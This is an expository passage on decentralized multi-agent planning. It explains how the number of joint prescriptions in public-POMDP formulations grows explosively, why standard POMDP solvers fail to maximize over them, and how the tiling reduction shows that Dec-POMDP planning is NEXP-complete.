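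Announcements in the bit-naming game are free, but often the same action both earns a reward and gives something away. The Tiny Hanabi Suite, a set of small test games that Sokota and colleagues use, contains a simple case. Two players each receive one of two cards, with all four deals equally likely. Player 1 chooses A or B in full view of player 2, who then chooses a or b. Their shared payoffs are:

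| Player 1's card, player 2's card | A, a | A, b | B, a | B, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, i | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I, ii | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| II, i | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| II, ii | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The coordinator first chooses one of four prescriptions for player 1. After seeing player 1's action, it updates its belief about player 1's card and chooses a prescription for player 2. Working backwards gives the value of each opening:

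| Player 1's prescription | Does its action reveal its card? | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A with card I, B with card II | Yes | 2 |
| B with card I, A with card II | Yes | 2 |
| Always A | No | 1.5 |
| Always B | No | 2.25 |

The best opening hides player 1's card, but this loses the team nothing because answering a is optimal for player 2 after B, whatever the cards are. Knowing the card would help player 2 after A, but the team would still average only 1.75. A pooled planner that saw both cards would average 2.5, because it would have player 1 choose A in (I, i), the one deal where B earns nothing.

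### Counting the coordinator's actions

Nayyar and colleagues conclude that existing POMDP algorithms can solve the coordinator's problem. In practice, that depends on how many joint prescriptions there are.

Let $S_i$ be the set of local states that agent $i$ could be in, given the public history. A prescription picks one of $|A_i|$ actions for each of them, and it can make each choice independently of the others. Agent $i$ therefore has $|A_i|^{|S_i|}$ prescriptions. Any prescription for one agent can go with any prescription for another, so the number of joint prescriptions is

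$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} |A_i|^{|S_i|}.$$

For $N$ similar agents, this is $|A|^{N|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of local states per agent and not the number of states in the game. Even small games show how far this exceeds the number of joint actions:

| Game | Joint actions | Joint prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-naming | 4 | $2^4 = 16$ |
| The same game with ten symbols instead of two | 100 | $10^{20}$ |
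| Two agents with five actions each and 2 and 3 local states | 25 | $5^5 = 3{,}125$ |

The last row is an example from Sokota and colleagues. In the ten-symbol game, each agent has ten local states and ten possible answers, so it has $10^{10}$ prescriptions. Checking all $10^{20}$ joint prescriptions at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years.

If every observation is public, each agent has only one possible local state, so a prescription is just an action. Nayyar and colleagues show that the coordinator's problem then becomes ordinary centralized control, an MPOMDP. The coordinator has more joint prescriptions than joint actions only when agents have private information.

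Agents, local states and actions do not all affect the count equally. Take two agents with five actions and three local states each, and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Joint actions | Joint prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15,625 |
| One more action for each agent | 36 | 46,656 |
| One more local state for each agent | 25 | 390,625 |
| One more agent | 125 | 1,953,125 |

The number of actions per agent is the base of the power, and the numbers of agents and local states are in the exponent. Doubling the number of actions per agent here multiplies the combined agent's action count by 64. Doubling the number of agents, or the number of local states per agent, squares that count to about 244 million.

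Adding a local state doesn't change the number of joint actions, so a game with few joint actions can still have a huge number of joint prescriptions. The number of states in the game is also a poor guide. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, note that in a brute-force search, more states only increase the time needed to evaluate each joint policy, and that increase is linear.

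Public information reduces the number of options the coordinator must compare, because it can handle each public history separately. Nayyar and colleagues give an example in which two agents see the same public bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. An agent's policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each agent has $2^4 = 16$ policies and the team has 256 joint policies. The coordinator needs to compare only 16 joint prescriptions for each value of the public bit, or 32 in all.

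### When nothing is public

In many Dec-POMDPs there are no public observations, so the coordinator learns nothing during play. But it still knows which prescriptions it has issued, and from these it can work out how likely each situation is. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, arrived at this case independently of Nayyar and colleagues. They call the coordinator's belief the occupancy state:

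$$\eta_t(s, \theta) = P(\text{state } s \text{ and joint history } \theta \text{ at step } t \mid \text{all earlier joint prescriptions}),$$

where a joint history $\theta$ lists every agent's past actions and observations.

The current occupancy state and the next joint prescription determine the next occupancy state. Chance still affects what happens to the agents, but the coordinator doesn't observe it, so it can fix its whole sequence of joint prescriptions in advance. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence is equivalent to solving the Dec-POMDP, and that the value is a maximum of linear functions of the occupancy state, so alpha vectors work here as they do in a POMDP. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) describes the difficulty as having to select the rules for all the agents at once.

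Dec-Tiger, the game with a tiger behind one of two doors, is a convenient example. At each step, each agent either opens one of the doors or listens, and then hears the tiger on the left or right. If both agents listen, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the sounds at that step are random and the game resets, with the tiger again placed behind a random door. An agent that listened while its partner opened a door cannot tell that the game has reset.

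If the first joint prescription is for both agents to listen, the occupancy state afterwards has eight entries:

| Tiger | Both hear left | Agent 1 hears left, agent 2 right | Agent 1 hears right, agent 2 left | Both hear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.36125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.01125 |
| Right | 0.01125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.36125 |

The coordinator could now tell both agents to open the door on the opposite side from the sound. With probability 0.7225, both hear correctly and earn 20. With probability 0.255, they hear different sides and open different doors, for a payoff of −100. With probability 0.0225, both open the tiger's door, for −50. The expected payoff is about −12.2, compared with −2 if both listen again. A pooled planner would open a door only when the two sounds agreed, for an expected payoff of about 17.9 in those cases. The coordinator cannot order this because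 neither agent knows what the other heard.

A second round of listening gives each agent more possible local states. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that an agent with a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, so its policy needs to cover only sequences of observations. If each agent has $|O|$ possible observations, there are $|O|^t$ such sequences after $t$ observations. The coordinator therefore has $|A|^{N|O|^t}$ joint prescriptions, a number that grows doubly exponentially with time because its exponent grows exponentially.

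A joint policy consists of one joint prescription for each step, so the number of joint policies is the product of the numbers of joint prescriptions. For horizon $h$ it is

$$|A|^{N(|O|^h-1)/(|O|-1)}.$$

With two agents, three actions and two observations, Dec-Tiger has the following counts:

| Horizon | Local states per agent at the last step | Joint prescriptions at the last step | Joint policies for the whole game |
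|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 81 | 729 |
| 3 | 4 | 6,561 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 8 | 43,046,721 | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 16 | about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ | about $3.8 \times 10^{29}$ |

The number of joint actions is 9 at every step.

Adding agents makes the counts even larger. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* uses an example with 12 agents, each with two actions and two observations. If each agent makes two decisions, it has 8 policies, but the team has $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, joint policies. A third decision raises the team's total to about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$.

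A lone agent also has a doubly exponential number of policies. With Dec-Tiger's three actions and two observations, it would have $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, for a horizon of four. A POMDP solver avoids this growth because the agent's belief replaces its history, so there are only three actions to compare at each belief. The coordinator's belief gives the probability of each agent's possible private histories, but the coordinator does not know which one the agent has experienced, so a prescription still needs an entry for every possible private history.

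If private information eventually becomes public, the number of joint prescriptions can stop growing. Nayyar and colleagues' model includes teams whose members share all their observations and actions after a fixed delay, so an agent's local state covers only its most recent observations. If the agents in Dec-Tiger shared information this way, the number of joint prescriptions would never exceed 81 with a delay of one step, 6,561 with two steps, or about 43 million with three.

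### Trade Comm

Trade Comm, a game that Sokota and colleagues use as a test, has only a few moves but an enormous number of prescriptions. Each of two players privately receives one of 12 items at random. Player 1 says one of 12 words to player 2, who then says one of 12 words back. Each player then privately requests one of the 144 possible trades of one item for another. The team gets 1 if both players ask to swap the items they hold, and 0 otherwise.

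A perfect policy is easy to describe: number the items, say the number of your own item, and then request the correct trade. It wins every time, whereas the best policies that involve no coordination win only once in 144 games. But before the coordinator can find the perfect policy, it faces these choices:

| Decision | Actions available to the player | Prescriptions for the player |
|---|---|---|
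| Player 1's word | 12 | $12^{12}$, about $8.9 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Player 2's word | 12 | $12^{12}$, about $8.9 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Each player's final request | 144 | $144^{12}$, about $7.9 \times 10^{25}$ |

The players make their final requests at the same time, so the coordinator has $144^{24}$, or about $6.3 \times 10^{51}$, joint prescriptions for that step, although there are only 20,736 joint actions.

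The numbers for the final request assume that each player could be holding any of the 12 items. If the words have revealed both items, only one entry in each prescription can affect the result, so the coordinator has 144 choices per player. That requires player 1's first prescription to give each item a different word. Only 12!, or about 479 million, of the $12^{12}$ prescriptions do so, which is roughly one in 18,600. Most of the others leave several items possible after some words, and each additional possible item multiplies the coordinator's choices for that player's final request by 144.

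Sokota and colleagues judge Trade Comm too large to solve by converting it to a public POMDP and running a standard solver. Earlier work using this method had handled only games with fewer than ten actions.

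## At which step does each kind of POMDP solver fail?

The public POMDP is an ordinary POMDP, so in principle any POMDP solver can run on it. In practice, the standard solvers all fail at the step where they compare every action available at a belief and keep the best. This step takes almost no time for a robot with five actions, but the coordinator's actions are joint prescriptions, and there are too many of them to compare.

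Suppose two players each privately hold one of 12 items, and both must say one of 12 words at the same moment. Each player has $12^{12}$ prescriptions, so the coordinator has $12^{24}$, or about $7.9 \times 10^{25}$, joint prescriptions. A computer that evaluates a billion of them per second would need about 2.5 billion years to find the best one for a single belief. In Trade Comm, where the players speak in turn, the final step can have $144^{24}$ joint prescriptions, which is the square of $12^{24}$.

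The complexity formulas below use $|A|$, $|S|$ and $|O|$ for the numbers of actions, states and observations in the POMDP being solved. For the coordinator's POMDP, these are the numbers of joint prescriptions, hidden histories and public observations.

### Exact value iteration

An exact update first computes the value of each of the $K$ old alpha vectors one step earlier for every action and observation, which gives $|A||O|K$ projected vectors. It then combines these into up to $|A|K^{|O|}$ new alpha vectors. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) gives the time this takes as $|S|^2|A|K^{|O|}$.

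For a single agent, the exponent $|O|$ is usually the worst part. Hansen's *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013, first published in 1998) described even the fastest exact update as prohibitively slow beyond about ten or fifteen states, actions or observations.

For a coordinator, the exponent can be harmless. Dec-Tiger has no public observations, so an update creates only $|A|K$ vectors. The problem is $|A|$, which is largest at the last step, when the agents have their longest histories. Value iteration starts at that step and creates one vector of immediate rewards for every joint prescription. With a horizon of five, it creates about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ vectors of 512 numbers each, which take up 7.6 million terabytes at eight bytes per number. Pruning would remove most of them, but the solver has to create a vector before it can test it.

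### Point-based solvers

Most of the well-known point-based solvers date from 2003 to 2008. They perform backups only at a chosen set of beliefs, so each backup takes far less computation. At a given belief, the solver takes each action and observation in turn and picks the old vector that is best for the belief that would follow. It adds these up to get one new vector per action, then keeps the one with the highest value at the given belief. For a set of $|B|$ beliefs, Pineau and colleagues put the amount of computation at $|S|^2|A||O|K$ for the projections, plus $|S||A||O|K|B|$ for choosing among them.

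Tag, a standard test problem in which a robot chases a moving opponent, has 870 states, 5 actions and 30 observations. With 100 old vectors, an exact update could create $5 \times 100^{30}$, or $5 \times 10^{60}$, candidates. A point-based update projects only $5 \times 30 \times 100 = 15{,}000$ vectors, then chooses among them at each belief. Both formulas contain the same factor $|A|$, so the reduction comes entirely from the terms for observations and old vectors.

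*Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) used one of these solvers to plan a search for the source of a smell, and notes that many of them share the same backup. The solvers differ in which beliefs they back up and in what order. PBVI, the method of Pineau and colleagues, backs up every belief in its set, then adds more beliefs and repeats.

Perseus (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) needs fewer backups. It picks a belief at random, backs it up, and removes every other belief whose value the new vector also improves. It repeats this with the remaining beliefs until none are left. Because one backup can improve the value of many beliefs, the solver can handle a much larger set. However, it still needs at least one backup, and that backup maximizes over all actions.

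HSVI searches forward from the initial belief and keeps both a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. As Smith and Simmons (2012) explain in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, it follows one path of actions and observations until the bounds are close enough, then updates them at each belief on the way back. At every belief on the path, it needs all the actions for three purposes:

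- To raise the lower bound, it computes a vector for each action and keeps the best.
- To reduce the upper bound, it finds the highest upper bound of any action. Each action's bound requires a linear program for every observation that could follow.
- To choose where to search next, it takes the action with the highest upper bound.

HSVI cannot safely leave actions out of the upper bound, because an omitted action might be better than all the ones it checked, and the result would no longer be an upper bound. It also cannot explore the action with the highest lower bound instead, because more work on a bad action can only raise its lower bound, so the search might never discover that the action is bad. Like HSVI, SARSOP builds a tree of beliefs reachable from the initial one and keeps two bounds.

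All these solvers were built for problems with many states and few actions, but the coordinator's problem often has few states and many actions. The first five rows of this table are single-agent test problems from Spaan and Vlassis and from Smith and Simmons. The last two are coordinators' problems.

| Problem | States or histories in the belief | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger-grid | 33 | 5 |
| Hallway | 57 | 5 |
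| Hallway2 | 89 | 5 |
| Tag | 870 | 5 |
| RockSample, largest version | 12,545 | 13 |
| Bit-naming with ten symbols | 100 | $10^{20}$ |
| Dec-Tiger, fifth decision | 512 | about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ |

### Tree search

POMCP, the tree search that plans during play, avoids computing values for a whole set of beliefs, but it still has to compare actions. Its exploration bonus is infinite for an untried action, so at each node the search tries every action once before repeating any.

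*Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* applied POMCP directly to the coordinator's POMDP. When a simulation reaches a new node, the algorithm creates a child for every joint prescription and stores a visit count and an average value in each. The agents' copies of the coordinator stay identical because the agents all use the same random numbers. As in the original POMCP, the estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values, given a correct belief and enough simulations.

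In the paper's example, two agents defend a computer network. At each step, an agent either blocks the attacks under its control or leaves them alone, and its detector may raise an alert. The agents learn each other's actions and alerts one step late. An agent's local state is its last action and its latest alert, which has four possible values, so each agent has $2^4 = 16$ prescriptions and the coordinator has 256 joint prescriptions. The average cost fell as the number of simulations increased.

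A node with 256 children is manageable. If the delay were two steps, an agent's local state would contain two actions and two alerts, and the node would have $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, children. For the two players with 12 items and 12 words, storing two eight-byte numbers for each of one node's children would take more than $10^{15}$ terabytes. The search would run out of memory before it could compare the joint prescriptions.

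DESPOT, another online planner, reduces the number of branches by keeping only the observations that arise in a fixed sample of random scenarios. It does not reduce the number of actions in the same way. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most online planners, including POMCP and DESPOT, enumerate every action at each sampled belief.

They also quote a convergence bound for planners that weight sampled states by how well they fit the observations. It has the form

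$$|A|\,(|A|\,C)^D e^{-tC},$$

where $C$ is the number of sampled states per belief, $D$ is the depth of the search and $t$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Because of the exponential term, $C$ needs to grow only roughly with the logarithm of $|A|$ to keep the bound small. That logarithm is about 60 for $12^{24}$ joint prescriptions. Estimating any one action's value accurately is therefore not the main difficulty, but the planner has to make a separate estimate for each of the $|A|$ actions.

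### Deep Q-learning

Deep recurrent Q-learning replaces the explicit belief with a neural network that has a memory. The network processes observations one at a time and estimates the value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The network usually has one output per action. Bhustali and colleagues trained a joint Q-learner with one output for each of the 81 joint actions in their maintenance problem, although it took beliefs as input instead of raw observations.

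On the public POMDP, the network would need one output per joint prescription. With $12^{24}$ outputs and 100 units in the layer before them, the final layer alone would have about $7.9 \times 10^{27}$ weights. The training data would also be too sparse, since the learner could try only a tiny fraction of the joint prescriptions even once.

A network can instead take the joint prescription as an input and return a single value. This keeps the network small, because a joint prescription in this example is a list of 24 words. But to find the best action, the learner would have to run the network on every possible list. It would have to repeat this search during training, because Q-learning updates each estimate using the value of the best action at the next step.

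Standard Q-learning works very well when the number of joint prescriptions is small. Sokota and colleagues ran tabular Q-learning on the public POMDPs of the six games in the Tiny Hanabi Suite, and it solved all six. None of the five algorithms that learned in the original games solved more than four.

### Actions, histories and branches

Pineau and colleagues give two reasons why POMDPs are hard to solve. The "curse of dimensionality" is that a belief has one entry for each state, and the "curse of history" is that the number of possible action-observation sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. For the coordinator, these correspond to the length of the belief vector and the number of branches in the search. A third difficulty is the number of actions at a single decision, which can stop a solver on its own.

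The ten-symbol version of the bit-naming game isolates it. The game has one decision, so the solver never has to update the belief or look ahead, and the belief has only 100 entries. But there are $10^{20}$ joint prescriptions. In Dec-Tiger, the belief vector does grow, but much more slowly than the number of joint prescriptions:

| Decision | Entries in the belief | Joint prescriptions | Public observations that can follow |
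|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 81 | 1 |
| 3 | 32 | 6,561 | 1 |
| 4 | 128 | 43,046,721 | 1 |
| 5 | 512 | about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ | 1 |

(The last column is always 1 because the coordinator never learns anything.)

More generally, if $N$ agents have $m$ local states each, there are at most $m^N$ combinations of local states. Even with only two actions per agent, there are $2^{mN}$ joint prescriptions, which is always more. Private information therefore adds more joint prescriptions than belief entries.

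The belief vector becomes the bigger problem when much of the game's state is hidden from every agent. Twenty face-down cards can be in $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, orders, even if each player has only two local states. A solver that lists every order would fail even if it had very few joint prescriptions to compare, but it can often sample the hidden states instead. The planner for the network defence example represented its belief with 400 samples. Exact updates can also handle fairly long vectors. Pineau and colleagues note that robots update beliefs over a million states in real time.

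Branching matters when there are many public observations. Their number is the exponent in the exact update, but only a factor in a point-based backup. A full search tree of depth $D$ has $(|A||O|)^D$ nodes at the bottom. The network defence example has 16 possible public observations at each step, so its tree could have 4,096 nodes after one step and about 16.8 million after two. Smith and Simmons's worst-case bound on the number of updates in HSVI includes a similar exponential term, although they found the solver much faster in practice.

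Making an observation public adds branches to the tree, but it can reduce the number of joint prescriptions because the agents have less private information for their prescriptions to cover.

### When observations arrive one step late

In *Tree-based Solution Methods for Multiagent POMDPs with Delayed Communication*, Oliehoek and Spaan (2012) studied a problem in which the belief stays short but the planner still has to choose prescriptions. After each step, every agent broadcasts its observation and action, and the message arrives one step later. The agents therefore always agree on the previous belief and joint action. Each agent also knows its own latest observation and can act on it before the others' messages arrive.

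The planner needs a belief only over the game's states, of which the test problems had between 2 and 100. A prescription maps an agent's latest observation to an action. If $\beta$ is a joint prescription and $\beta(o)$ is the joint action it produces after joint observation $o$, then

$$Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + \max_{\beta} \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, Q(b^{a,o}, \beta(o)).$$

Hsu and Marcus showed in 1982 that this value function is a maximum of linear functions of the belief, as in a POMDP. Alpha vectors can therefore represent it.

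Incremental pruning is one of the best exact methods for POMDPs. It combines the vectors for two observations and prunes the result, then adds the vectors for the remaining observations one at a time, pruning after each addition. This avoids building the huge list of all combinations for all observations before pruning. Pruning early is valid because a single agent can choose what to do after each observation independently.

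With delayed messages, a solver can't choose the vector for each joint observation independently. If agent 1 hears the tiger on the left, its first action must be the same in the plans for both joint observations, because it doesn't yet know whether agent 2 heard left or right. A vector that looks useless for one joint observation may therefore be the only one compatible with the choices made for another.

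Oliehoek and Spaan explain that it doesn't work to solve the problem as if the messages arrived immediately and then discard the vectors that violate these links. The solver may already have pruned a valid vector because an invalid one had a higher value.

A simple adaptation handles the links by running incremental pruning separately for each joint prescription and then merging the results. This multiplies the time a backup takes by nearly the number of joint prescriptions. The delayed problem has fewer candidate vectors than the problem with immediate messages, but the solver can no longer use the shortcut that made the larger set manageable.

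Oliehoek and Spaan compared this loop with their own tree-based method on six two-agent test problems. Both methods computed exact solutions.

| Problem | States | Joint prescriptions | Horizon | Loop (seconds) | Tree with caching (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 81 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| OneDoor | 65 | 256 | 3 | 304.72 | 53.64 |
| GridSmall | 16 | 625 | 2 | 64.03 | 3.93 |
| Meeting on a 2 × 2 grid | 16 | 390,625 | 2 | 382,093 | 171.07 |
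| Dec-Tiger with creaks | 2 | 531,441 | 2 | 109.27 | 63.14 |
| Cooperative box pushing | 100 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,832.98 | 132.13 |

The loop took more than four days on the meeting problem with a horizon of two and hit the time limit with a horizon of three. The time depends on more than the number of joint prescriptions. Dec-Tiger with creaks has more joint prescriptions than the meeting problem but took less than two minutes. Dec-Tiger has only two states, which probably leaves far fewer useful vectors to process for each joint prescription.

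The tree-based method builds a joint prescription one joint observation at a time. Each choice of joint action limits which joint actions are possible for the next joint observation. Different partial choices often leave the same options open, so the method stores the result for each set of options and reuses it. In the meeting problem, it visited about 2% of the tree. On GridSmall and OneDoor, it even took less time than Oliehoek and Spaan needed to compute a backup for the version with immediate messages.

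A solver can therefore avoid handling each joint prescription separately. But the agents in these problems have very little private information, because they share everything older than one step and have at most six observations each. Even so, the tree-based method visited 2.3 million nodes on the box-pushing problem.

### How large the solved games were

In 2021, Sokota and colleagues gave a figure of fewer than ten actions for games tackled with a public POMDP and a standard solver. They were counting actions in the original game, not joint prescriptions.

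Enumerating actions still limits solvers in newer work. Liang and colleagues describe exhaustive enumeration of actions as a basic constraint on modern online planners. In the maintenance problem of Bhustali and colleagues, SARSOP was limited to 81 joint actions even though it did not have to use prescriptions. POMCP did run on joint prescriptions in the network defence example, but each agent had only two actions.

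### Would a faster computer or a better solver be enough?

A faster computer helps very little because the number of joint prescriptions grows exponentially. With 12 words, each additional local state multiplies the number by 12. A computer a million times faster could handle only five more entries in the same time, and the joint prescription in the example already has 24. Adding a thirteenth item and a thirteenth word would multiply the number by more than 1,100. Even a computer that evaluated a billion billion joint prescriptions per second would need two and a half years for the original maximization.

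Choosing better beliefs or doing fewer backups would not help either, because the first backup would never finish. The solver has to avoid the full maximization.

One way to do this is to sample. Spaan and Vlassis call the full maximization "clearly infeasible" for very large action sets, and they propose taking the best of a random subset instead. Perseus suits this approach because it only requires that a belief's value does not fall. If none of the sampled actions improves the value, it keeps the old vector. They show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best of $n$ uniformly sampled actions is in the top fraction $\epsilon$ of all actions, provided that

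$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)}.$$

This formula does not depend on the size of the action set, so a solver needs only 459 samples to be 99% sure of finding an action in the top 1%, even if there are $10^{20}$ actions.

An action can be in the top 1% and still be poor. In the ten-symbol game, the best joint prescriptions, such as having both agents say their own symbol, win 10% of the time. A random joint prescription wins 1% of the time on average, and fewer than one in a hundred wins 4% or more. The best of 459 samples will usually win 4% of the time, less than half the optimal rate. Only $10!$ of the $10^{20}$ joint prescriptions are optimal, so uniform sampling would take about 28 trillion draws on average to find one. This is far fewer than checking all of them would take, but far too many for a game that a person can solve in a minute.

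Liang and colleagues avoid the maximization by penalizing departures from a reference policy, which gives each action some probability. With this penalty, the best solution is an average over actions, weighted towards those with high values, so the solver can estimate it from samples. Its convergence rate depends on the number of sampled actions instead of the total number of actions. The solver handled robot problems that required planning up to 3,000 steps ahead.

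For those robots, a very fast motion planner supplied good action sequences to sample. A coordinator would need something equally good at suggesting joint prescriptions. If the reference policy made all $12^{24}$ joint prescriptions equally likely, the penalty for committing to one would be about $60/\eta$, where $\eta$ is a constant, while the team's reward in Trade Comm is at most 1. A small $\eta$ would therefore keep the solution close to random play. If $\eta$ were large enough to make the penalty negligible, the average would depend on a few excellent joint prescriptions that the samples would almost certainly miss.

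A faster solver would therefore have to treat a joint prescription as a table of separate choices, as the tree-based method did for delayed messages. Planners designed for teams do this by solving integer programs or improving one agent's prescription at a time. They can often find a good joint prescription without listing every possible one, but even a single exact maximization is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

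## What has been proved about the difficulty of planning for a team?

The central complexity theorem for teams is that no algorithm finds the best joint policy in polynomial time in every case, even with only two agents. The standard POMDP solvers all fail at maximizing over joint prescriptions, but that failure alone would not rule out a better algorithm.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how much the time or memory needed to solve them grows, in the worst case, with the length of the problem's description. Planning becomes a yes-or-no problem if we ask whether some joint policy has an expected reward of at least a threshold $K$. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

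Five classes matter here, and each contains the ones before it:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length.
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The proof is the list of values.
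- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, at most $2^{n^k}$ steps for a description of length $n$ and some fixed $k$.
- NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs of exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time.

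P and EXP provably differ. Nobody has proved that any two neighbouring classes on the list differ, although most theorists believe that P is smaller than NP and that EXP is smaller than NEXP.

A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that keeps the answer the same. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

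### From one agent to two

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis classified the two single-agent problems in 1987. Bernstein and colleagues added the Dec-POMDP in 2000:

| Problem | Who decides, and on what information | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process (MDP) | One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One agent with partial or noisy observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents, each with its own observations | NEXP-complete |

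These results assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Without some limit, a short description could specify a very long game, since 30 binary digits are enough to write a horizon of a billion steps. The problems are at least as hard without the limit, but in 2002 Bernstein and colleagues listed their exact complexity for arbitrary horizons as an open question.

The key difference between planning for a POMDP and for a Dec-POMDP is what the planner can discard. A single-agent planner can go through the histories one by one, find the best action at each, pass the value back and discard its intermediate results, so it never has to compare whole policies. This takes exponential time, but the planner only has to keep the current path in memory.

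A planner for a team cannot discard its record of one branch before searching the next. If agent 1 has made the same observations in two branches, it must take the same action in both, so the planner has to remember which action it assigned to each local state. With two possible observations per step, an agent has more than a billion possible local states after 30 observations.

The problem is still in NEXP, because a joint policy can serve as the proof. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) gives the argument. Since the horizon is shorter than the number of states, a table with an action for every local state has at most exponential length. Given this table, the checker can go through the exponentially many sequences of joint observations, compute the expected reward and compare it with $K$.

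If the agents can communicate without penalty, they can pool their observations. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, found that the problem's complexity then drops back to PSPACE-complete.

### The tiling game

To prove that the Dec-POMDP is NEXP-hard, Bernstein and colleagues started from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. Its input is the side length $n$ of a square grid, a list of tile types, and rules for which types may be neighbours horizontally and vertically. The task is to decide whether the grid can be filled so that type 0 is in the upper left corner and all neighbours obey the rules. The puzzle is so hard because the input gives $n$ in binary. Twenty binary digits are enough to specify a grid about a million squares wide, which takes about a trillion tiles to fill.

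Bernstein and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two grid positions at random, one bit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the first position and agent 2 only the second. Each agent then names a tile type for its own position, and the environment makes four checks:

- If the two positions are the same, the agents must name the same type.
- If agent 1's position is the upper left corner, agent 1 must name type 0.
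- If agent 2's position is directly to the right of agent 1's, the rules must allow the two types side by side in that order.
- If agent 2's position is directly below agent 1's, the rules must allow the two types in that vertical order.

The team gets 0 if it passes every check that applies and −1 if it fails any of them.

If the puzzle has a solution, both agents can learn the same solution in advance and always score 0. Conversely, if some joint policy has an expected reward of 0, it must pass the checks for every pair of positions, because any pair can come up. The first check forces both agents to assign the same type to each position, and the other three ensure that this shared tiling is a solution. The team can therefore reach an expected reward of 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

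On a 4 × 4 grid, a position takes four bits, so the environment flips eight coins, four for each agent. Each agent ends up in one of 16 local states. With three tile types to choose from, each agent has $3^{16} = 43{,}046{,}721$ prescriptions for its only real decision. The team has about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ joint prescriptions, but only nine joint actions.

At least one check applies to 53 of the 256 pairs of positions. If the only rule about neighbours is that they must be of different types, a chessboard pattern of types 0 and 1 solves the puzzle. Swapping the two types gives a pattern that also keeps neighbours different. But if agent 2 uses the swapped pattern while agent 1 uses the original, the team fails on all 16 pairs of equal positions and all 24 pairs of neighbours, so its expected reward is −40/256, or about −0.16.

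The game is easy for a pooled planner, which sees both positions and can choose a suitable pair of types for each pair of positions without committing to a single tiling. It scores 0 whenever the rules allow some tile to the right of type 0 and some tile below type 0, even if the puzzle has no solution.

The reduction also has to be efficient, so the environment stores only how the two positions compare. Storing the positions themselves would require a separate state for every pair, which would make the game's description exponentially longer than the puzzle's. The environment picks the bits of the horizontal coordinates from lowest to highest, alternating between the agents, and then does the same for the vertical coordinates.

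Two coordinates are equal if every pair of bits matches. The second is one larger than the first if the pairs, read from the lowest bit up, begin with any number of (1, 0)s, continue with a single (0, 1) and match from then on. For example, 3 and 4 are 011 and 100 in binary, which gives the pairs (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The environment needs little memory to follow this pattern because it never has to store the numbers.

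The game's description therefore grows slowly with the grid, while the number of prescriptions explodes:

| Side of the grid | Coin flips | Final local states per agent | Prescriptions per agent with three tile types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 43,046,721 |
| 8 | 12 | 64 | about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | about $1.4 \times 10^{122}$ |
| 1,024 | 40 | 1,048,576 | a number with about 500,000 digits |

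### Two agents are enough

Every row of this table has two agents, so the hardness comes from the number of local states, not the size of the team. The problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one, so reducing a team from ten agents to two does not move it into an easier complexity class.

Planning for a large team still takes a lot of computation, because the game's tables grow exponentially with the number of agents. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that this growth is almost always in the size of the input and rarely in the complexity class.

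The shared reward makes planning somewhat easier. Allen studied two competing teams in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. Under one definition of rational competition, the problem is complete for NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$, the class of problems that NEXP computations can solve when given instant answers to NP problems.

### When the agents together can see the state

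In the tiling game, neither agent can see how the two positions compare. The problem might seem easier when the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state. Bernstein and colleagues call this special case a decentralized Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP.

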